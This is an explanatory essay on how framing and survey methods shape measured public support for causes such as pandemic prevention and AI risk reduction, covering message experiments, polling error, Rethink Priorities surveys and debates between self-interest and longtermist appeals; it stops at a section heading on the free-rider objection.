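# Public support for reducing AI risk, and how altruistic causes are framed

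## What does it mean to frame an altruistic cause, and how is the effect measured?

An altruistic cause mainly benefits people or animals other than its supporters, as campaigns against global poverty and factory farming do. Campaigns to prevent human extinction are newer and fit this definition less well, because everyone who hears the appeal is also in danger. Campaigners have to decide how to present their cause. Social scientists call this framing, which means presenting the same cause or policy through one consideration rather than another. People who want governments to reduce AI risk, the risk that advanced artificial intelligence does harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction, now face this decision.

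A self-interest frame tells the audience that they, or those close to them, will benefit or stay safe. A moral frame appeals to duty, compassion or justice towards others. Pandemic prevention suits both. In March 2020, as COVID-19 was reaching the United States, Jordan, Yoeli and Rand (2021) wrote the same health advice both ways for *Don't get it or don't spread it*. Some people read that the virus was "a serious threat to you" and learned how to "keep yourself safe". Others read that it was a threat "to your community" and learned how to "keep your community safe". Nearly all the remaining text was identical. The two versions don't match the definitions exactly, because a community includes the reader's own family and neighbours. A purer moral frame would concern people the reader will never meet.

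Outside experiments, speakers often use both frames at once. In January 2021 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, head of the World Health Organization (WHO), urged rich countries to share vaccines for both moral and self-interested reasons (WHO, 2021). He warned of "a catastrophic moral failure" if they did not. He then cited a business group's estimate that hoarding could cost the world economy up to $9.2 trillion, almost half of it in the wealthiest economies, and concluded that sharing was "in every nation's own interests".

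Small changes of wording can have a similar effect. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a 2005 American survey in which 51% favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting them assist patients "in committing suicide". Changing the frame is different from changing what people are asked to weigh up. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action to remove Saddam Hussein, but support was 43% when Pew added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. The longer question gave respondents another consequence to consider, so the 25-point gap does not measure the effect of framing alone.

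### How effective altruism came to mix its causes

Much of the argument over framing comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good for others. The movement first focused on global poverty. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in a 1972 essay, "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", that people in rich countries ought to give far more to people in desperate need. In 2009 Toby Ord, Bernadette Young and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in Oxford, with 23 members. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charities they judge effective. In 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The two groups needed a name for the charity they would both belong to, and "Centre for Effective Altruism" won a vote among 17 people.

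The same reasoning applied to farmed animals. If suffering matters no matter who suffers, a cheap way to spare millions of hens from cages is worth comparing with a cheap way to prevent malaria. Concern about extinction also drew on longtermism, the view that protecting future generations, including very distant ones, is a key moral priority, or, in its strong form, the key priority. By June 2025 Coefficient Giving, a large American funder with ties to the movement, had directed more than $4 billion in grants to fields including global health, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and the risks of advanced AI.

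Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Global catastrophic risk is the risk of a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. A plague that killed a third of the world's people and left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The public is unlikely to make this distinction without an explanation, and survey researchers do not always make it either. For example, Rethink Priorities, a research group that has tested the movement's vocabulary, gave American respondents the same description for both terms.

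This mixture of causes led to a dispute about framing. Someone in London who pays for mosquito nets in Malawi gets no protection from them, and someone who campaigns for hens gets nothing in return. But a programme that stops an engineered pandemic also protects the people who pay for it. Campaigners can therefore present it as a duty to future generations, as help for people alive today, or as self-preservation, and members of the movement disagree about which framing is honest and which one works. Which one works is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what "works" means.

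### Four things that "support" can mean

A person may like the idea of pandemic prevention and agree that the government should fund it, but care about it much less than about rents and never do anything for it. Reports of "public support" can refer to people's opinion of a cause, their agreement with a policy, the priority they give the cause, or what they do for it.

Liking is the easiest response to obtain because it requires no sacrifice or commitment from the respondent. Agreement with a policy is more specific because the question names something a government would do. Neither measures salience, which is how important people consider an issue compared with others.

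Salience is also hard to measure, because the result depends heavily on whether the pollster supplies a list. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked Americans which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Of those given a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered in their own words. The difference was larger for issues missing from the list, which 43% of the people who answered freely named, compared with 8% of those who had heard the list. Including a little-discussed danger on such a list will probably make it look more salient than it is, while leaving it off may make it almost disappear from the results.

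The last sense of support is action, such as voting, donating or writing to a representative. Support in polls can differ widely from support in this sense. A pollster who had worked on a ballot measure for background checks on all gun buyers wrote in The Hill that polls find 80% to 90% of American voters favour such checks, yet ballot measures to introduce them won between 48% and 63% of the vote. He partly blamed the ballot papers, which replaced a simple idea with dense legal language. If he is right, polling error doesn't explain the whole gap. Voters' preference for leaving things as they are may also explain some of it. *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (2021) reports that research by Jonathan Robinson, Christopher Warshaw and John Sides showed that polls overestimate support for very liberal or very conservative ballot initiatives, perhaps because of this preference.

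Asking people what they have done, or will do, is only a partial remedy. Respondents tend to overstate how much they give to charity and how likely they are to vote, since most people want to look good.

### The measuring tools

The agree/disagree poll is the cheapest and most common instrument. Respondents read a statement, such as "The government should spend more on preventing pandemics," and say whether they agree. With a good sample, the result is a rough estimate of how many people will endorse that statement. It is a poor guide to how they would trade the policy off against anything else, and it is prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement they are shown.

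A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between stated alternatives, such as more money for pandemic prevention or lower taxes. Respondents can't simply agree with a statement, and the question can include the cost of the policy. Pew recommends this format over agree/disagree questions. However, the pollster writes both alternatives, and pairing the favoured option with a weak one will inflate its support. People who hold neither view also have to choose one.

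Both kinds of poll record current opinion. To find out whether a frame changes opinion, researchers use a randomised message test, which randomly assigns people to read different messages, or none, and then compares their answers. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, and a difference too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the messages.

In the pandemic experiment, Jordan and colleagues divided 988 Americans into four groups. One group read nothing, and the other three read about the threat to themselves, to their community, or to both. Everybody then rated, from 0 to 100, how firmly they intended to wash their hands more often, stay at home and take other precautions. The average was 76.4 in the group that read nothing, 79.2 after the personal message, 81.9 after the community message and 79.8 after the combined one. Measured as the difference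 from the group that read nothing, the effects were 2.8, 5.5 and 3.4 points. Only the community message's effect was clearly statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

In late April, with the pandemic far advanced, the same team ran a larger version with 3,985 people, and the personal and community messages raised intentions by almost the same amount, 3.6 and 3.3 points. The researchers had also rewritten the messages and changed the list of precautions, so timing may not fully explain the change. A later Japanese replication, *Self-Interested Framed and Prosocially Framed Messaging Can Equally Promote COVID-19 Prevention Intention*, also found the two frames equally effective. The result of a single message test is therefore specific to its wording, its participants, and when it was run.

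Most experiments of this type have two further limits. First, the participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, whose workers are younger than the country as a whole. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair but doesn't make the groups representative of the country. Second, the outcome was an intention, recorded minutes after reading. In December 2020 the team tried to measure behaviour by sending the three appeals to 152,556 newsletter subscribers and counting how many signed up for a contact-tracing app. The combined appeal may have done best, but the randomisation was imperfect and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

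Campaigns with dozens of candidate messages often start with something quicker, best-worst ranking, which market researchers call MaxDiff. Each respondent sees perhaps four messages from a longer list, picks the best and the worst, and then does the same with other sets of four. The simplest score for a message is

(times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown.

If a message appears in 400 sets and respondents pick it as best 160 times and as worst 40 times, it scores (160 − 40) / 400 = +0.30. The method separates items that would all get four out of five on an ordinary rating scale. But every set produces exactly one best and one worst, so if all messages appear equally often, the scores add up to zero, and a message can rank first even if the whole list is useless. The choices also show only what respondents like or find convincing, which may just reflect what they already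 believed. Rethink Priorities used a very simple variant of this method when it asked people to pick their most and least preferred items from a single list of nine.

A focus group is a guided conversation, usually among fewer than a dozen people. Survey organisations run them early on to learn how people think about an issue and whether they understand the planned questions. A moderator may discover that participants associate "existential" with French philosophy. Percentages from a focus group are meaningless because the group is far too small and a confident speaker can sway the others.

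### How far a result can mislead

Suppose that a poll of 600 randomly chosen adults finds 52% in agreement that the government should spend more on preventing pandemics, and 48% against. A different 600 people would have given a slightly different answer. The margin of error expresses this sampling error; Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, call it "wiggle room". At the usual 95% level of confidence, and for a result near 50%, it is about

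1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 600) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

If the pollster repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within 4 points of the true figure. The 52% is therefore compatible with a true figure anywhere from 48% to 56%, so the poll does not establish that a majority is in favour. The lead is even less certain, because when chance raises one side's share it lowers the other's. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that this makes the margin on the gap between them about twice as large. With a margin of 8 points, the 4-point lead could be anything from a lead of 12 to a deficit of 4.

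Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. Estimates for subgroups are less precise because they rely on fewer respondents. In Pew's example, a sample of 1,067 has a margin of 3 points, but the 160 or so Hispanic respondents within it have a margin of 8. Message tests compare two samples, each with its own error, so with 600 people per message, the margin on the difference between two messages is nearly 6 points. Detecting an effect of 2 or 3 points, the size of the gap between the personal and community messages in March 2020, can take thousands of people per message when the outcome is a yes-or-no answer. When a small experiment finds "no difference" between frames, it has often had too few participants to detect one.

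A larger sample does not remove acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured this bias by asking some respondents about a statement and others about its opposite, for example that Pope Francis had, or had not, endorsed Donald Trump. Across 53 questions in the United States and China, the two versions usually gave different estimates of the same belief, and in the worst cases the ordinary wording overstated it by 40 to 50 percentage points. They suggest that some people default to "agree" when a question is new to them or they are unsure, which is likely to be the case for many questions about existential risk.

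They correct for this by asking both versions and assuming that the bias is equally strong in each. If 56% of a second sample agree that the government should *not* spend more on preventing pandemics, the remaining 44% count as supporting more spending. Averaging this with the 52% from the first version gives 48%, which is no longer a majority. The estimated bias is 4 points, as large as the sampling error but always in the same direction.

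Who paid for the poll can matter too. *The Impact of Partisan Sponsorship on Political Surveys* reports three experiments that varied whether people learned of a partisan sponsor. The effects were minor, although the researchers had expected dramatic ones. The larger worry is that a sponsor can choose which results to publish, as when a campaign commissions several polls and releases the one it likes. Silver Bulletin's *Why you should mostly ignore "internal polls"* estimates that published American presidential campaign polls lean on average about 3 points towards the candidate who paid. In 2014 a released poll had the Republican congressman Eric Cantor 34 points ahead in a primary that he lost by 11. Advocacy groups commission much of the polling on their own causes, and they also choose the questions. If one of them had paid for the pandemic poll, a 3-point lean could account for most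 of its 4-point lead.

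## Which causes and labels does the public prefer?

Most Americans will call almost any good cause important when a survey asks, so one cause's score means little unless it is compared with other causes' scores. The broadest comparison of the causes that effective altruists favour comes from Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, a repeated online survey of US adults. The first wave ran from July to September 2024 with 4,890 respondents, and the second ran from February to April 2025 with about 5,600.

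### How Americans rate ten causes

In both waves, respondents saw the same ten causes, each with a brief description. Some rated each cause's importance out of 10. The others rated how much they supported or opposed "charitable donors giving money" to each cause, from −3 to +3.

In the second wave, cancer research had the highest averages for both importance (8.9) and donations (2.4), followed by mental health (8.6 and 2.2). Civil rights and nuclear weapons both averaged 8.3 for importance, and global health and development, which includes work on poverty, ranked fifth. Pandemic preparedness, existential risk and AI risk were in the lower half for importance, and farmed animal welfare and climate change tied for last at 7.4. AI risk and nuclear weapons had the lowest donation averages, at 1.1, and the other donation averages fell between 1.1 and 2.2.

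Even the lowest of these scores is favorable. The causes rated most and least important are only 1.5 points apart, and on average people supported donations to all ten. Respondents did not have to give anything up when answering either question.

In the first wave, Rethink Priorities estimated that about 69% of US adults would be more supportive of donations to cancer research than to global health. This figure is a "probability of superiority", the estimated chance that a person rates one cause above another, where 50% means no difference. It measures how common the preference is, not how strong. Respondents did not have to choose between the two causes. The same method suggests that about 75% would rate cancer research as more important than farmed animal welfare.

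The two leading causes could both help respondents or their families. The description of mental health gave better access to care in the United States as an example, so its lead over global health may partly reflect a preference for helping at home. Effective altruists have quite different priorities. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that only 19% of respondents to their own 2024 survey gave mental health top or near-top priority, the smallest share for any cause.

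The respondents belonged to online panels that people choose to join. To adjust for this, Rethink Priorities modelled how answers varied with age, education, party and other traits, then applied the model to the make-up of the population. The adjustment can't remove differences that nobody measured. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the first wave. This is less of a concern because the causes it funds did not rank highest.

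### Where the parties disagree

In the first wave, Democrats rated the importance of climate change 8.7 on average and Republicans rated it 5.8, so its low overall ranking reflects disagreement more than indifference. Cancer research scored 8.9 to 9.0 among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

Democrats rated most causes higher than Republicans did. The gaps were moderate for global health, farmed animal welfare, civil rights and pandemic preparedness. The gap for AI risk was small, closer to the gap for cancer research than to the one for climate change. The second wave showed much the same pattern, and Jacomassi, in *Which charitable causes do U.S. adults care most about?*, lists AI risk among the causes with fairly consistent support across parties. A campaign on AI risk could therefore start with an audience that, as of early 2025, had not split along party lines.

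Donald Trump returned to office between the two waves and made deep cuts to American foreign aid, but no cause's average rating changed reliably. Republicans' rating of the importance of global health fell by 0.25 points and independents' by 0.11, but the overall decline was small enough to be due to chance. Rethink Priorities planned to use a third wave to see whether the decline continued.

### Moderate and controversial descriptions

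*Pulse* used only one description of each cause, and a different one might have changed the cause's score. Rethink Priorities examined this in the first of three pilot studies it published in November 2024. About 1,400 US adults each read about eight causes, with either a moderate or a deliberately controversial description randomly chosen for each cause. They then rated how much they would like or dislike a movement that promoted giving resources to that cause.

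The moderate description of AI risk was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The controversial one mentioned threats from AI that could lead to human extinction. For factory farming, the moderate description was about reducing suffering and promoting alternatives, while the controversial one was about ending factory farming and campaigning against eating animal products.

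Controversial descriptions generally scored lower, but the size of the drop varied a lot. Factory farming fell from fairly popular to one of the least popular causes on the list, and "digital sentience", the welfare of AI systems that may be conscious, also had a large drop. Climate change and pandemic preparedness had no drop, although the controversial pandemic text warned of "the destruction of humanity", so such warnings evidently don't always put people off. Rethink Priorities suggests that COVID-19 may have made them sound less alarmist for pandemics than for other threats. The drop for AI risk was between these extremes, so it remains unclear from the study whether campaigners should avoid the word "extinction" when they talk about AI.

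Several pairs also differed in more than tone. The moderate climate description proposed using less fossil fuel, and the controversial one proposed carbon capture or geoengineering. Those are different policies, so the gap between the two descriptions doesn't measure framing alone.

### Labels with and without an explanation

In the second study, Rethink Priorities tested names by dividing about 2,100 US adults into three groups. One group rated a set of terms, another rated their descriptions without the terms, and the third rated both together. The terms included "effective altruism", "existential security", "longtermism" and "global catastrophic risk reduction". As a benchmark, the researchers added "positive action", a vague, pleasant phrase that few people would object to.

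"Longtermism" did badly in all three groups. When respondents also picked their favourite and least favourite items, they chose it most often as their least favourite and least often as their favourite. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did well when people saw only the term, finishing only slightly behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving". It still did well once people read the description, while the two "giving" terms lost their advantage.

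Most terms scored lower without a description, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer. They probably didn't know what the words meant. Testing names alone therefore partly measures how easily people can guess their meaning, which gives "effective giving" an obvious advantage over "existential security".

Unfamiliarity can't fully explain the unpopularity of the word "longtermism", since its description was unpopular too. But that description was an abstract moral claim about a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while the description of catastrophic risk listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. Because the descriptions differed in this way, the results don't show that people reject every appeal to future generations, and Rethink Priorities warns against that conclusion.

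In the third study, about 1,200 UK adults rated broad ideas and specific causes, each with a name and a description, on a scale from 1 to 7. AI safety averaged 6.00 and global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, with pandemic preparedness close behind. Effective giving scored 5.65, about the same as effective altruism and climate action. Longtermism scored much lower, at 4.75, but still above the neutral point of 4. The researchers estimate that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism, 61% above effective giving, and 51% above global catastrophic risk reduction. Breadth evidently doesn't explain longtermism's low score, because global catastrophic risk reduction is also a broad label and did as well as the specific causes.

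Everyone in this study rated every item, which invites comparison and may make the gaps look wider than they would to someone who saw only one label. The order also changed when the researchers asked which topic people wanted to learn more about. Global catastrophic risk reduction and AI safety still led and longtermism was still last, but pandemic preparedness ranked much lower, perhaps because people felt they had heard enough about it after COVID-19.

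Before releasing these findings, Rethink Priorities posted six questions about them on Manifold, a prediction-market site, to test whether people could predict the results without hindsight. The bettors got four of the six wrong.

| Question | Bettors' favourite | Actual winner |
|---|---|---|
| Which do UK adults like more, effective giving or AI safety? | Effective giving (72%) | AI safety |
| Which do UK adults like more, effective altruism or global catastrophic risk reduction? | Effective altruism (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
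| Which do UK adults like more, effective giving or pandemic preparedness? | Effective giving (62%) | Pandemic preparedness |
| Which would more UK adults like to learn about, AI safety or pandemic preparedness? | Pandemic preparedness (67%) | AI safety |
| Which term do US adults like more, existential security or global catastrophic risk reduction? | Global catastrophic risk reduction (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
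| Which term do US adults like more, longtermism or existential risk reduction? | Existential risk reduction (70%) | Existential risk reduction |

If the odds had been well judged, the bettors should have got about four of the six questions right, which is the sum of the six probabilities. They got only two right, but six overlapping questions are too few to rule out bad luck. In all three questions about what British people like, the bettors expected the charitable idea to be more popular than the danger, but the danger won.

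The studies can't show how the public would respond to the label "effective altruism" today. Rethink Priorities estimates that in 2024, 12% of US adults would claim to have heard of the term, but only 1% to 2% could give even a loose account of it. In the same research, 8% claimed to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. Among people who didn't know the movement, 73% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 59% of Republicans felt positive about it after reading a definition.

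Since then the label has become a political target. Forlini (2026) reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking the movement for promoting AI "doom". The Department of War posted that its focus was "Americanism, not effective altruism". Singer (2026), citing *The Economist*, replied in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it. Even if so, many Americans may now be hearing the name for the first time from its opponents, and the 59% among Republicans may well be out of date.

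### Why people can like AI safety and still rank it low for donations

AI safety came first in the British study, but AI risk tied for last in the American ratings of donations. This is partly because respondents were comparing different things. The British respondents compared AI safety with longtermism, effective altruism and a few other items, while the Americans compared AI risk with cancer research. The studies also differed in country and wording, since "AI safety" describes something people want and "AI risk" something they fear.

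The questions also differed, since one was about liking and the other about whether donors should give money. People may want a problem solved without thinking charity can solve it. In a March 2024 survey reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 251 Americans rated how far various actors could reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to. On a scale from 1 to 7, governments averaged 5.78, companies 4.87, non-profit organisations 3.90 and ordinary citizens 3.04. Someone with these views could strongly favour regulating AI and see little point in donating to an AI charity.

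Importance and support for donations were closely related for every cause except nuclear weapons, which Americans ranked fourth for importance and joint last for donations. Rethink Priorities suspects that people don't know of any donation that would make a difference. This explains less of AI risk's low rank for donations, because AI risk was also in the lower half for importance. Americans probably approve of work on AI risk but find it less pressing than cancer or mental health, even though their worry about AI had grown since 2023. A low rank for donations is a bigger problem for charities trying to raise money than for campaigns for legislation.

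### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

Longtermists have a particular reason for giving extinction priority over other disasters, which is that it would also destroy the whole of humanity's future. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment to isolate this reason, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, turned it into a survey question. Participants considered three outcomes:

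- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

Most people rank A as best and C as worst. The researchers asked those who did so whether the difference in badness was greater between A and B or between B and C. The step from A to B adds four times as many deaths as the step from B to C. But humanity could recover from B, so the step from B to C is greater only if the loss of all future generations weighs more than the deaths. The researchers counted people who chose the step from B to C as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

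Only 23% of the British participants who saw the original question thought that the difference between 80% of people dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying. To find out why, other participants were randomly assigned to altered versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and a fourth said that survivors' descendants would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The whole experiment was repeated with Americans. Oxford students and people who named existential risk as their most important cause saw only the original and fourth versions.

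| Participants (total number) | Original | Zebras | Sterility | Reminder of the future | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British adults (1,251) | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American adults (855) | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students (196) | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| People committed to reducing existential risk (71) | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

All the altered versions significantly raised the share among British and American adults, except the sterility version in the United States, where the increase could be due to chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend not to think about the long term unless prompted. People pay more attention to the future of the species when the victims are zebras or when nobody dies.

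The reminder is the most relevant version for campaigners because it was only a few sentences long and used an argument that longtermists actually make. It roughly doubled the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, but at least half still disagreed. It also made the expected answer fairly clear, which may have influenced some participants. The utopian version had a larger effect, but it asked participants to assume a future that campaigners can't promise. In an earlier study by the same team, 183 Americans expected that if humanity survived, its future would be only about as good as the present.

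The last row of the table partly explains the trouble with labels. Nearly all people who devote themselves to existential risk have an intuition that most of the public lacks, and "longtermism" names that intuition. The label "global catastrophic risk" only requires people to agree that enormous numbers of deaths would be terrible. Still, the public has some concern for the future. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans why extinction would be bad, the reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died.

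### How much priority people give to preventing extinction

In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 66% to 70% of American and Chinese participants thought that extinction within the next century would be bad. Most of the others called it neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% thought it would be good.

How high a priority people give to preventing extinction depends on how they are asked. In July 2022, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". In March 2024, a different group of 251 Americans ranked it sixth of eight issues on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The ranking forced people to choose, so it is the better guide to what they would put first. People disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about any other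 issue, so a sizeable minority probably ranked it near the top.

Disbelief in the danger doesn't explain the low rank. The median American in the 2022 survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median of 143 Chinese participants was 15%, although the difference between the countries could be due to chance. But the median American said extinction would have to be 30% likely to deserve the highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

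Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities with arguments. In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. This was meant to emphasize how much worse human extinction would be, and it lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Yet the two groups gave almost identical answers when they then weighed extinction against healthcare, education and other issues.

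In a second experiment with 568 Americans, some participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in calculating expected value, which means multiplying how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. Most learned it well enough to solve practice problems, but their priorities didn't change either. The training also unintentionally lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

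The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, though perhaps participants didn't see how to apply the training to extinction. The priority people gave to preventing extinction varied more between the experiments than the effect of the arguments did. On nearly the same question, untrained participants leaned slightly towards preventing extinction in the first experiment and slightly towards the everyday issues in the second. Both experiments also described extinction in general terms, with AI as one of several examples, so they didn't test whether a message about one concrete danger would do better.

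## Can the case for reducing existential risk rest on self-interest?

In Coleman and colleagues' experiments, arguments about how bad extinction would be did little to change people's priorities. Some campaigners would leave those arguments out. If an engineered pandemic or a badly designed AI system could kill everyone within a few decades, people have a personal stake in preventing it, whatever they think about future generations.

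### "You and everyone you know"

The best-known version of this argument is the blogger Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). It cited a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Most people under about 50 could expect to live to see it, and if the AI did not share human goals, it might kill "you and everyone you know". Yet effective altruists often opened by asking whether people's descendants in the year 30,000 matter as much as people alive today. Alexander thought philosophers who believe they do should say so, but that this was an inefficient way to make anyone else worry about the danger. People who hear about the danger first don't have to accept a disputed moral premise, and any argument that follows is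 about whether the danger is real.

He also doubted that longtermism often changes what people should do. To find a case where it did, he had to invent a choice between saving a billion people from poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and only the loss of future generations favors trying to prevent the war. Real funders almost never face such a choice. Most of the biosecurity projects longtermists were funding aimed to prevent pandemics in the next 10 to 30 years.

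Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who doesn't really consider himself a longtermist, had made much the same case in February 2022. In *Post 45*, he argued that people need only accept either that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in their lifetime or that engineered disease has at least a 0.1% chance.

Both writers replace a moral premise with an empirical one, which may be just as hard to accept. As one reply to Alexander noted, a longtermist can treat AI as the top priority even if the risk is one in a thousand over 30 years, because so many future lives are at stake. Someone who thinks only about the next few decades needs the risk to be 1% or more to do the same. Another respondent, who often talked to newcomers, found it much easier to interest them in future generations than to convince them that AI might kill them personally. That was in 2022, and the difference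 presumably shrinks as AI improves.

In August 2022 a co-founder of the effective altruism group at Microsoft went further and argued that preventing extinction isn't altruism in the ordinary sense, because people who fear the end of the world mostly want themselves and their families to survive. The organiser thought that by treating this as a branch of altruism, the movement had put off people who would have worked on the problem for their own reasons, as well as people who wanted to help the poor and were surprised to find so much concern about AI. The organiser also worried that colleagues who came to a talk about mosquito nets and then looked up the movement would feel tricked, and proposed a separate movement for preventing extinction.

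This argument explains people's motives better than it defines altruism. Critics replied that people who campaign against climate change also expect to suffer from it, and that nobody calls them selfish. But advocates for reducing existential risk don't need to settle the definition, because even if preventing extinction is altruistic, some potential supporters may respond to danger to themselves and not to a duty to others.

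Claire Zabel, who led a team at Open Philanthropy that worked on growing the longtermist community, gave similar advice in a memo written in July 2022 and published in June 2023. She wanted recruiters to talk more about existential risk and the approach of powerful technologies, and less about effective altruism and longtermism. She argued that if everyone in the field forgot how they had got there, they probably wouldn't choose moral philosophy as the main way to recruit others. She also felt it was slightly dishonest to introduce people to a general philosophy of doing good while expecting them to end up working on one particular problem.

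Zabel acknowledged the main evidence against her advice. A surprisingly large share of the people doing useful work on existential risk had come through effective altruism, and in 2022 she knew of relatively few who had joined because of the danger alone. She therefore recommended experiments and a medium-sized shift of effort, while keeping the effective altruism route open. She proposed appealing to both self-interest and morality, by warning people that they and their loved ones might die because of a small group's recklessness and calling it "good and noble" to try to stop this.

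### MacAskill's reply

William MacAskill, who was then promoting a book about longtermism, replied in a comment under Alexander's post. He thought the movement should promote both ideas and see which caught on, but he himself preferred to promote the weaker form of longtermism.

He replied in part that people who know a subject well are poor judges of how it sounds to newcomers, and that the best message depends on the audience. For example, "We care about future generations" and "We care about the unborn" are close in meaning but could provoke very different reactions. He also doubted that extinction was the easier message, because most people working on existential risk, including him, thought that AI accounted for most of it, and many members of the public dismissed AI risk as a hobby of technology executives or a doomsday cult. He cited early message tests by Rethink Priorities in which,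 he said, longtermism did about as well as existential risk. Another commenter objected that two of the three most successful messages were mainly about risk. Rethink Priorities' later studies found the word "longtermism" unpopular.

His more fundamental argument was that campaigners should promote their goals rather than the means to them, because the best means can change. He gave the example that some people told to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken. That may make sense for them, but it is bad for animals, since it takes many more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat. His other example was the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s, which left environmentalists hostile to one of the best sources of clean energy.

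MacAskill thought a campaign based on fear of extinction could go wrong in similar ways. People who want only to survive have little reason to worry about a future in which everyone lives but AI permanently locks in bad values, and he believed that much of the future's expected value could be lost this way. If AI progress slowed and the danger receded, these supporters might lose interest instead of turning to the next most important problem, and those who had warned them would lose credibility. People who learned how powerful AI could become might also want it sooner. They could decide that the chance of an extremely long and happy life was worth what they saw as a small risk, a view he said was already common in Silicon Valley.

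How much these objections matter depends on the campaign's goal. Nanda conceded that a movement built around AI and pandemics might miss the next great problem, just as one built only around global poverty might never have taken up AI. That would be a serious loss for a movement that hopes to keep its members for life. It matters less to a group that wants one safety law, since the law stays in force even if its supporters lose interest in the long-term future. The last objection, that the appeal creates opponents, applies to both.

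### Could self-interest be a reason to want AI sooner?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose early work helped to found longtermism, has since examined this possibility in detail. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered only the interests of people alive today. His simplest model offers two choices: launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, immediately, or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

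(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any x below about 97%.

The threshold is so high because the model assumes that success would give people 1,400 years of life. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the same formula would give 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The model also treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. When he adjusts the model to allow for such caution, he finds somewhat longer delays worthwhile.

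Waiting can also make AI safer, which the first model leaves out. When Bostrom includes this, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many cases he finds it best to develop AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Old and sick people gain most from speed, because they may not survive a delay. The earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity.

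In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach, though it may be one component of a better one. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was still alarmed, and objected in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that Bostrom's calculation leaves out what people want, including their concern for future generations. He expects the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

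Häggström offers no survey to support his prediction about the average person. If he is right, MacAskill's worry applies mainly to the minority who expect AI to defeat ageing, and appealing to self-interest is more likely to backfire with technology investors than with the general public. The worry also concerns the speed of development more than its safety. For any given launch date, everyone alive is better off if the risk is lower. Self-interest is therefore a more secure argument for making AI safer than for delaying it.

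### The free-rider objection

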